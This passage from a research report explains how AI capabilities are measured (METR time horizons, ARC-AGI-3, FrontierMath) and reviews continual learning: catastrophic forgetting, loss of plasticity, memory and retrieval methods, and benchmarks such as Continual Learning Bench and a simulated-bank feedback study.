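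Neither algorithm is usable in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula would have to be for Anthropic's algorithm to overtake the best existing methods. For one simple class of formulas, it would need about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Majdoddin, who also worked with Claude, reduced this to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The models solved a precise theoretical problem, but a practical algorithm would require new ideas.

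### How METR measures time horizons

Single runs say little about what models can do routinely. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then giving the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a curve of the same shape as the one for test scores earlier. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

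P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the model would succeed on 92 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 64-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability would be 3.2 hours. These hours measure how long the tasks take a human, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model reasons for 16 hours.

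In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The choice of tasks affects these numbers considerably. When METR (2026) updated its collection of tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the model had not changed. The update also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about tenfold to 17-fold a year. Estimates for the best models are also imprecise because few tasks are hard enough for them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee,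 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours.

METR also notes that it does not report a horizon at 99 per cent reliability, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A program can pass every automatic test and still be hard for anyone else to maintain, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using such tests.

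A model can sometimes do more than its time horizon suggests. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that in May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at roughly 16 hours, a figure METR called noisy. The same model found the weakness in HAWK that experts had missed for two years. METR measures the length of tasks an agent completes half the time, while the HAWK run needed only one success, which Anthropic could confirm by running the attack.

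METR has also tested what happens as an agent spends more on one task. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person get the same improvement for the same money. The task came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each 1 per cent gain in speed cost people about $2,500 of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models could each spend up to $10,000 on a run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300, and above that budget people got more improvement for the same money.

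This is closer to a plateau than anything in the record runs, and it happened on a task that can be scored by timing, so an automatic check does not guarantee that long runs will produce better results. However, the plateau was specific to those models. By November, METR found that newer ones usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

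Models' training data covers mathematics and programming extensively. ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, instead puts a model in small game-like environments without giving it the rules or the goal. The model has to work out how to win by trying actions and observing the results. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

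In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, the same model scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. The adapted harness therefore added almost 30 points with no change to the weights, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Claude Fable 5.2 only if that score is counted.

In ARC-AGI-3, a model must learn the rules of each game from its own actions, a kind of learning that mathematics benchmarks mostly do not test. This learning happens in the context window during a short game, so we cannot infer from a perfect score whether the model would remember the rules a week later or could master something that takes a person months.

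### Where answers are hard to check

Together, these results rule out a low ceiling on problems with checkable answers. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the whole Riemann hypothesis. Days later, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that he had not expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

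The longest reasoning runs of 2026 are weaker evidence that longer reasoning caused the results, because developers changed the models, training, harnesses and number of agents at the same time between 2025 and 2026. A cleaner test would run one model on the same hard problem at many budgets, using one long chain in some trials and many agents in others, and would report the failures too.

Proof is also only part of mathematics. The hundreds of results OpenAI released on 6 October included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Lean had verified the proof, but Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Russell Impagliazzo, a co-author of the exponential time hypothesis, told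 AFP in The Standard that a mathematician's way of thinking is often worth more than the solution. Impagliazzo expected AI to take over most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, though perhaps only until the next year's models.

Checking a result can take longer than discovering it. Mythos took a week to find its AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in it. They were not cryptographers, and an expert might have been quicker. But unlike the HAWK attack, this one required far too much computation to run, so they had to check it by working through the argument.

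OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed everyday research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. In METR's tests, public models completed tasks of up to 27 hours at about the October rate, so the time horizon on OpenAI's own work was roughly a tenth as long.

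Naam uses OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks seriously overstate what AI can do. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, while real work is messier. Naam also finds that the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. METR accepts part of this criticism. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its November review of Anthropic, warned that the company's capabilities index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

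OpenAI's figures show a large gap, but they also show the success rate doubling in seven months. The two measurements differ in how the tasks were chosen as well as in how messy they are. OpenAI's employees decided which work to hand over and may have kept the easiest or the hardest for themselves.

The gap depends on more than whether a program can check the answer. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users, even though tests can at least partly check code. This may be because serving code has to fit a large system whose quirks the agents must rediscover in each new session, like the use of UTC in the example of the failing tests. If so, some of these failures happen because the agents lack knowledge of the job, which longer reasoning can't always supply.

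## What counts as continual learning

An engineer who works on a large system for months learns facts about it, such as which service logs times in UTC, and also gains skill, such as a sense of where to look for faults. An agent that learned continually would gain both from its own work.

In this report, continual learning means improvement that comes from experience after release, helps with later tasks, and lasts beyond the session in which it arose. It doesn't matter where the system stores the improvement.

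Researchers define continual learning differently. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, cite a widely used definition in which a model learns from a continuous stream of data and adapts while preserving what it already knows. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, include learning within a single session as the lowest of three levels, below external stores and changes to the model's parameters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, count learning during use only if the system writes back something that affects its later behaviour, because longer reasoning can improve one answer but usually leaves the system unchanged. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) also excludes a frozen model with a temporary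 context, but accepts that external memory can retain information.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes, because keeping an improvement can require replacing outdated beliefs. For example, if a client changes banks, an agent that still uses the old account number will send money to the wrong place.

One way to measure continual learning is to run a system twice on the same later tasks, once with everything it has accumulated and once after a reset. The tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* suit this comparison because they share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, which a system can discover only by carrying something over from one task to the next. The later tasks have to be new, or the test may measure only recall. For example, an agent that looks up its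 note about a function that assumes local time is recalling a fact, but it has gained some skill if it checks for a time-zone fault in an unfamiliar program that fails every day at midnight.

### Five mechanisms that resemble it

In-context learning and external memory leave the weights alone. The other three mechanisms change them, but that does not make them continual learning.

Developers periodically train new versions of their models. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, report that the most common way to add a lot of new data has been to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. Customers can also pay to fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples of their own work. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count either retraining or fine-tuning as continual learning, because someone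 has to decide to make each update and the system does not adapt continuously by itself.

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it processes an input. For example, the model can train on a long document by predicting each next token before it answers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a version that resets the weights between inputs. If the system kept the changes and they improved its later work, it would be learning continually.

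| Mechanism | What changes | How long it lasts | Who benefits | Skill or recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Text in the context window | Until the session ends or the text drops out | The user of that session | Both, within the session |
| External memory | Notes, files or stored programs | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | Whoever shares the store | Mostly recall, but stored procedures can add skill |
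| Periodic retraining | The weights | Until the next version | All users of the new version | Both |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | The weights, or a small set added to them | As long as the customer uses that version | That customer | Mainly skill at the tasks in the training examples |
| Test-time training | Some of the weights | Often only until the input ends | Usually the user of that request | Either, depending on the method |
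| Continual updates to the weights | The weights | Across sessions, unless later updates erase it | One user or all, depending on which copy changes | Both, if the updates work |

### How new learning erases old

For most of its history, research on continual learning dealt with the last row of the table, mainly catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that add one to a digit or a digit to one, then the corresponding 17 sums for two. According to French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the first set fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth round.

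People forget too, but more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. As they did, they forgot the old pairs only gradually.

A network with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A requires an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. If the weights start at zero, training raises them equally and stops at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Task B requires an output of 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets task B right, but its output for task A has risen from 2 to 4.

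With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the model would solve both tasks, outputting 3 for task B and 2 for task A. Training did not find this solution because it reduced only the error on task B.

French traces forgetting to the shared weights that also allow networks to generalise. Early researchers reduced forgetting by making different patterns use different parts of the network, but these networks generalised less well to new examples.

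Developers can prevent forgetting completely by freezing the weights, but then the model's weights can't learn anything either. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, which means keeping old abilities, and plasticity, which means being able to gain new ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures how tasks affect each other with two quantities. For two tasks learned in order, they are

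backward transfer = (score on A after learning B) − (score on A just before learning B)

forward transfer = (score on B after learning only A) − (score on B before learning either)

Backward transfer was −100 percentage points for McCloskey and Cohen's network. It is zero for a frozen network, which neither forgets nor improves, and positive for a student whose arithmetic improves while studying algebra.

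### Replay, regularization and added capacity

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Suppose the two-weight network alternates between the tasks and fully corrects its error each time. After task B, its weights are 3 and 1. Task A changes them to 2 and 0, task B to 3 and 0, and task A to 2.5 and −0.5. Every round halves the remaining error, and the weights approach 3 and −1, which give the right answer on both tasks. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* notes that a very simple replay method, GDumb, outperformed many sophisticated ones on standard benchmarks. However, replay requires storing the old data, which takes space and may breach users' privacy. Some systems instead train a second network to generate imitations of the old examples.

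Regularization adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to earlier tasks. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

where L_B is the error on the new task, w_i* is the value of weight i after the old task, F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If task A ignored some third weight that task B could use, F₃ would be zero. Training could then raise w₃ to 2 without a penalty, and both answers would be right.

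The method does badly even with only two weights. Task A depends on them equally, so let both F values and λ be 1, and let L_B be half the squared error. Training settles at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, where the model outputs 2 for task B instead of 3, and 3 for task A instead of 2. The penalty treats each weight separately, even though lowering w₂ would offset the effect of raising w₁ on task A.

The remaining family of methods adds capacity. A progressive network freezes its existing weights and adds a new set of units for each task, with connections that let the new units use the outputs of the old ones. It forgets nothing, but it grows with every task and needs a label identifying the current task. A language model can do something similar with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, each trained for one purpose.

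### Networks that stop being able to learn

A network can become worse at learning new tasks, even when it no longer needs its old abilities. Dohare and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. They ignored forgetting and measured only how well a network learned each new pair. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, and sometimes worse.

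This loss of plasticity also appeared when the tasks built on each other. A network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time, and continued to practise the old ones. At first it beat networks trained from scratch on the same objects, so the earlier training was helping. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind them, and at 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than theirs. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk while the friction of the floor stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every time.

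During the ant's training, most of the network's units became inactive. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found another warning sign. Before a network fails on a new task, the error surface loses its curvature in most of the useful directions, and the usual training algorithm makes little progress.

Dohare and colleagues kept networks plastic by resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random values at each step, a method they call continual backpropagation. They concluded that sustained learning needs a random component. Their results make this less certain, because a penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, let the image networks keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the ant problem, that penalty alone worked less well than continual backpropagation. They did not test large language models, which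 would have cost far too much to train so many times.

### Fast and slow memory

Mammals avoid much of this interference, possibly because their brains learn at two speeds. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly builds general knowledge. The hippocampus replays those experiences over time, so the neocortex learns from new ones mixed with old ones. This theory helped inspire replay in machine learning.

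A rat experiment in French's review shows why the mixing could matter. Rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8 seconds. When the delay went back to 40 seconds, they relearned it no faster than they had learned the 8-second delay, as if the original training had left no trace. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly.

A model can also use a record of individual events to answer questions that nobody had in mind during training. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) discusses language models that have learned from training that X is Y's son but cannot say who X's parent is. The same models answer easily when the original sentence is in the context window. In experiments on several problems of this kind, a model did better when it could retrieve the relevant past experiences, although the experimenters made sure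 that the retrieval system supplied the right ones. Changing the weights is therefore not always the better way to store an experience.

### Lampinen's criticism of the field

Some researchers have argued that the field's standard tests pushed research in the wrong direction. Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, reviewed papers from four major conferences and found that most assumed tight limits on memory, which restrict how many old examples a system can keep for replay. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) objects to the common practice of testing whether methods can sort inputs into a growing list of categories, since a method that works on that task may fail on others.

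In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen argues that the field concentrated on interference in small networks, and that scale and pretraining have since removed much of it. Language models are trained in several stages on very different material, and Lampinen says this would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. A network that appears to have forgotten something also often keeps that knowledge in its earlier layers, and needs only some retraining of its output layer to recover it.

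In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), including Lampinen, tested the effect of network size. They withheld a rare task for more than a thousand training steps at a time. Small networks learned a little of it at each exposure and forgot it before the next, while larger ones kept most of what they had learned and built on it. They argue that a large network learns the common tasks so thoroughly that little error is left to correct, so further training on those tasks hardly changes the weights. They found the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, where only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

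This is good evidence that interference is less fundamental than McCloskey and Cohen's result suggested. But developers choose the training data, can mix in old examples, and test a model before they release it. A model that learned from whatever its users gave it would have none of those protections. Larger models don't always forget less. Hou and colleagues cite a study of continued fine-tuning in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights, though other work they cite found that part of such losses can be recovered.

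Researchers also disagree about how normalization affects plasticity. Lampinen says that layer normalization, a standard component of language models that rescales the numbers passing between layers, helps preserve plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization made the loss of plasticity worse in their networks. The two claims may concern different kinds of normalization, and neither shows what would happen in a large model trained for years.

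Lampinen considers positive transfer the main unsolved problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, yet they don't always learn a new field as efficiently as that practice would suggest. They often learn well within a context window, but nobody has a general method for retaining what they learn beyond it.

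Lampinen sees two ways forward. Developers might combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them when needed, and later trains on their contents. In that case the main obstacles are cost and engineering. Or developers might have to remove the sharp boundary between the context window and the weights, since natural learning systems work together over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime.

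### Four hard cases

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel compared prompting a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils. The teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. A pupil might learn from them not to bite the reed, but would still need practice to develop breath control.

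A released model is more like a professional saxophonist who has forgotten last week's rehearsal than a beginner, and for that player a page of notes about tempo and solos might be enough. A model can also practise many times within a session, which the pupils could not. The case for changing the weights is strongest when a job needs a skill that the model didn't learn in training, that is hard to put into words, and that takes more than one session to build. Patel also reported that Claude Code would often undo a hard-won optimisation after condensing the session into a summary, because the summary left out the reason for it. Better notes would fix that without changing the weights.

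A system can gain new abilities while its weights stay fixed. An analogy is a bookkeeper who loses every memory and all effects of practice overnight but keeps a complete, perfectly indexed notebook. The bookkeeper can look up what a client said on the phone. The notebook can also hold checklists and spreadsheet formulas, which help the bookkeeper do the work better as well as recall facts. Hou and colleagues describe a similar agent, Voyager, which writes programs as it explores and saves the useful ones to run again.

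However, a perfect index helps only when the bookkeeper thinks to consult it. An experienced colleague might notice that an invoice looks odd before having any reason to open the page on fraud. An agent's notes can also be flawed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that agents with frozen weights still face a stability–plasticity trade-off, because edits to a shared prompt can interfere with other tasks or overwrite earlier lessons.

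A model retrained every month on everyone's sessions is the reverse case. Its weights do change, and a lesson from one office can help users everywhere. But it cannot use this morning's phone call until the next version, and one client's habits may have little effect among millions of sessions. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* calls frequent new versions a release cadence and says that this is not continual learning. That seems too strict if the training data come from the model's own work, because the service as a whole then improves from experience, though slowly, and keeps the improvement. A reply to Patel's essay describes the AI 2027 scenario, in which the interval shrinks to a week and eventually a day, and more and more of the data come from on-the-job work. Even with daily retraining, the model would depend on its context or notes between updates.

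The last case is an agent whose context window holds six months of work. Patel's test of learning on the job is whether, after six months, an AI video editor would understand a channel and its audience as well as a person would. This agent would still have every draft and comment in its context. Because its session would never have ended, the difference between in-context and continual learning would have no practical effect, even though its weights would never have changed. Its cached keys and values would also influence each new token, much as weights do.

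No current context window is nearly that long. An agent writing 41 tokens a second, the estimated rate for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, would produce about 1.2 million tokens in an eight-hour day and 150 million in 125 working days. Even one day's output is more than Anthropic's recent models can hold. A longer window would not be enough on its own, because models use information in long contexts unevenly, depending on where it appears, as Hou and colleagues note. A record of its own mistakes could also mislead the agent, as it did the models without a thinking mode in Sinha and colleagues' tests.

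## Learning from experience with fixed weights

An agent with fixed weights can improve only if its past work is in the context window. The simplest method is to keep it all there, as the imagined video editor does with six months of drafts and comments. Other methods store the work outside the window and bring part of it back.

### The cost of keeping everything

To produce a token, a model uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, in every layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, has 80 layers. Each has 8 key-value heads, which store separate keys and values, and each head stores a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

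80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. An agent that got through a million tokens a day for 125 working days would fill about 41 TB, if the model's window were long enough. With ordinary attention, the hardware would also have to read all 41 TB to produce each new token. The same record as plain text would take about half a gigabyte, so text is cheap to store but expensive to keep in the window.

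Newer attention designs need less memory. DeepSeek-V3 compresses a token's keys and values into 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 0.07 MB per token, which reduces the total for the half-year to about 9 TB. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. The same arrangement in the Llama model would cut 41 TB to about 7 TB. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. A fixed-size block can't hold every detail of an ever longer text, so designs such as Kimi Linear keep ordinary attention in some layers.

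Models also use long contexts less accurately. *NoLiMa* (2025) hid a fact in a text and asked a question that shared few words with that fact. GPT-4o was right 99.3 per cent of the time with short texts and 69.7 per cent with texts of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Anthropic still warns in its documentation that accuracy falls as the context window fills.

### Summaries, notes and retrieval

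In compaction, the harness replaces a full conversation with a summary. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60 per cent of the facts and silently dropped some instructions about how to behave. If a second compaction lost the same share of what remained, 16 per cent of the facts would survive.

Users can influence what a summary keeps. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026) explains that the default summariser in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, favours brevity. It recommends a custom prompt that tells the summariser to preserve facts about the program's architecture.

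An agent can save notes for later sessions. The agent that repaired the time-zone fault could write a note about UTC and also a skill file, which is a set of instructions and scripts for a kind of task. The skill file could include a script that finds functions that assume local time. If the saved collection is too large to load at the start of every session, the agent or the harness has to use retrieval, searching for relevant entries and copying the best matches into the context window.

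An agent may not notice a mistaken sentence in its notes, but it can test a stored program by running it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that kept its memory as prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. Later versions wrote programs instead, including simulators whose output they could compare with the games they were playing.

Companies now build these methods into their products. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) lists memory features in Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. It also proposes that the software maintaining an agent's memory check each lesson against the working environment before storing it. Retrieval can still add irrelevant material to an answer. The newsletter Pathways AI complains that Claude's memory often does this, for example by relating a question about fruit flies to the user's job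 search.

Some models gain more from their notes than others. Anthropic reports that saved files improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Data Science Dojo describes another test, in which models answered a series of questions in separate sessions. Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its failures and guesses but rarely reread them. In its best runs, Fable 5 investigated its failures, checked the answers and wrote rules that it used on later questions. Better training before release can therefore make an agent better at learning with fixed weights.

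### Turning episodes into lessons

Many systems extract a lesson from the record of a task, because the full record is long and mostly useless for the next task. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, described an early agent that did this in simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant. Its notes from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt performance on new ones by 13 points, and further notes added another 7.

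*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons about strategy from both successes and failures. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, so the system can learn without a person or a program to check the result. Tablan and colleagues report that the method improved results on web and programming benchmarks. If the model misjudges an attempt, the system could store a false lesson.

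Repeatedly rewriting the lessons can also destroy them. Notes at jc-aiwiki describe a case in which a context of about 18,000 tokens shrank to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent. *Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tries to prevent this "context collapse". ACE adds, keeps or drops individual entries in a written playbook, so one bad edit can't erase the rest.

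### Learning from feedback at a bank

Tablan and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn from feedback that businesses already have, such as whether a customer's problem was solved. They work for the company that makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment. Their agents handled 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank, with GPT-5.2 playing the customers. The agents had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents, and solved a task only if they left the bank's database in the correct state.

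All the agents could search the documents, but the baseline agent kept nothing between conversations. The others received one of two grades of feedback after each conversation:

- Some learned only whether they had succeeded. After a failure, they could record what to avoid but not guess at the right action.
- Others also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

These agents then wrote a rule for what to do in a given situation and could search for that rule in later conversations. Each agent went through all 97 tasks four times. In a second experiment, each model read the rules the other had written after corrections but could not add to them.

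| Model | Memory | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
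| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

When given corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. When given only verdicts, Mistral Large went from 5 to 14. A verdict carries at most one bit of information, like the pass-or-fail reward in RLVR, while a correction shows the model what to do.

Verdicts did lead to more stable results. After learning from verdicts, Mistral again solved 88 per cent of the tasks it had solved in the previous round, compared with 65 per cent after learning from corrections. The difference may be partly because corrections helped it solve harder tasks. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with verdicts.

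But Mistral never solved 65 of the 97 tasks, even though the corrections gave it the right sequence of actions for every one of them. It could have failed to turn a correction into a useful rule, to find that rule again, or to apply it with a customer who might behave differently.

Memory written by one model also helped the other. Claude Sonnet 5 had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory. With Claude's rules, Mistral succeeded in 31 per cent of its attempts at these tasks, and its overall success rate exceeded that of Claude without memory. Mistral had solved only seven tasks that Claude never solved without memory. With Mistral's rules, Claude succeeded in 32 per cent of its attempts at those seven.

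In this experiment, agents mostly learned to handle situations that came up again. In the first round, they could already read lessons from earlier tasks, yet they did about as well as the baseline. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks had too little in common. They also argue that the agents were not just looking up answers to tasks they had already seen, since the simulated customers varied and a second model could use the rules. This shows that the lessons were more than transcripts, but not that they helped with new kinds of task.

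They ran each condition only once, and the feedback was always correct. Feedback in a real business can be late, missing or wrong.

### Measuring what an agent has learned

Ordinary benchmark scores can fail to show learning. The bank benchmark's strictest measure counts a task only if an agent solves it all four times, so an agent that fails once, learns the rule and then succeeds three times gets no credit. On this measure, Mistral scored 3.1 per cent without memory and the same with either kind of feedback.

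*Continual Learning Bench* instead compares each system's scores with and without its accumulated experience:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 available points, or 25 per cent. Measuring the gain this way separates learning from initial ability, since a strong model can score highly without learning anything.

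The benchmark has six sequences of problems, covering programming, databases, radio signals, disease studies, sales forecasts and poker. In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and scores higher if it uses fewer searches. Table names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions faster. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so the agent has to notice which of its earlier findings are out of date.

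The experimenters tested 12 combinations of model and memory system. The results for two of the models allow a comparison with the model held fixed:

| Model | How it kept its experience | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
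| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

*Continual Learning Bench* concludes that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems, but this is too strong, because Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4. The sequences are also short, at 12 to 120 problems, which favours keeping everything. Memory systems matter most when the history no longer fits in the context window, which the benchmark hardly tests. The results do show that an elaborate system can cost more than three times as much and leave the agent learning less.

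These models date from early 2026, and the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the same 12 systems in late November. Parth Asawa, the benchmark's creator, said in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) that Anthropic had used the benchmark to show that Fable outperformed Opus and Sonnet, but he gave no figures.

One common failure was holding on to an early belief. Asawa told Snorkel AI that models struggled to revise what they had learned about the database even when the experimenters told them about the migration. In the disease studies, misleading correlations appeared to confuse the models, and none learned the real pattern. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change in the environment and improved only after more practice under the new conditions.

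Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, examine a different problem: a sequence of tasks may offer little to learn. They built sequences of programming, research and language tasks in which later tasks can reuse parts of solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones, and compared them with "naive" sequences that don't guarantee such reuse. The naive sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the sequences designed for reuse showed clearer differences in how well agents learned new things.

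Shu and colleagues also found that memory could make agents worse. Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists results for one naive sequence of science tasks. ReAct, an agent without memory of earlier tasks, succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time. Two agents with memory succeeded 59.3 and 58.9 per cent of the time, and a third, which filtered out unreliable experiences, succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time. One of the two lower-scoring agents with memory did better than ReAct on a second measure of success.

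Help during the test can also be mistaken for learning. *AhaBench* (2026) gives models the same final test after different experience. Experience helped some models, but every model lost much of its improvement when the experimenters removed hints.

### When better context is not enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods, mostly on the small model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Two of them, ACE and GEPA, changed only the text the model reads. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The other methods trained the model's weights or compressed its context into a small set of learned numbers. The model learned from one dataset after another, and the experimenters tested it on earlier and later datasets as well as the current one.

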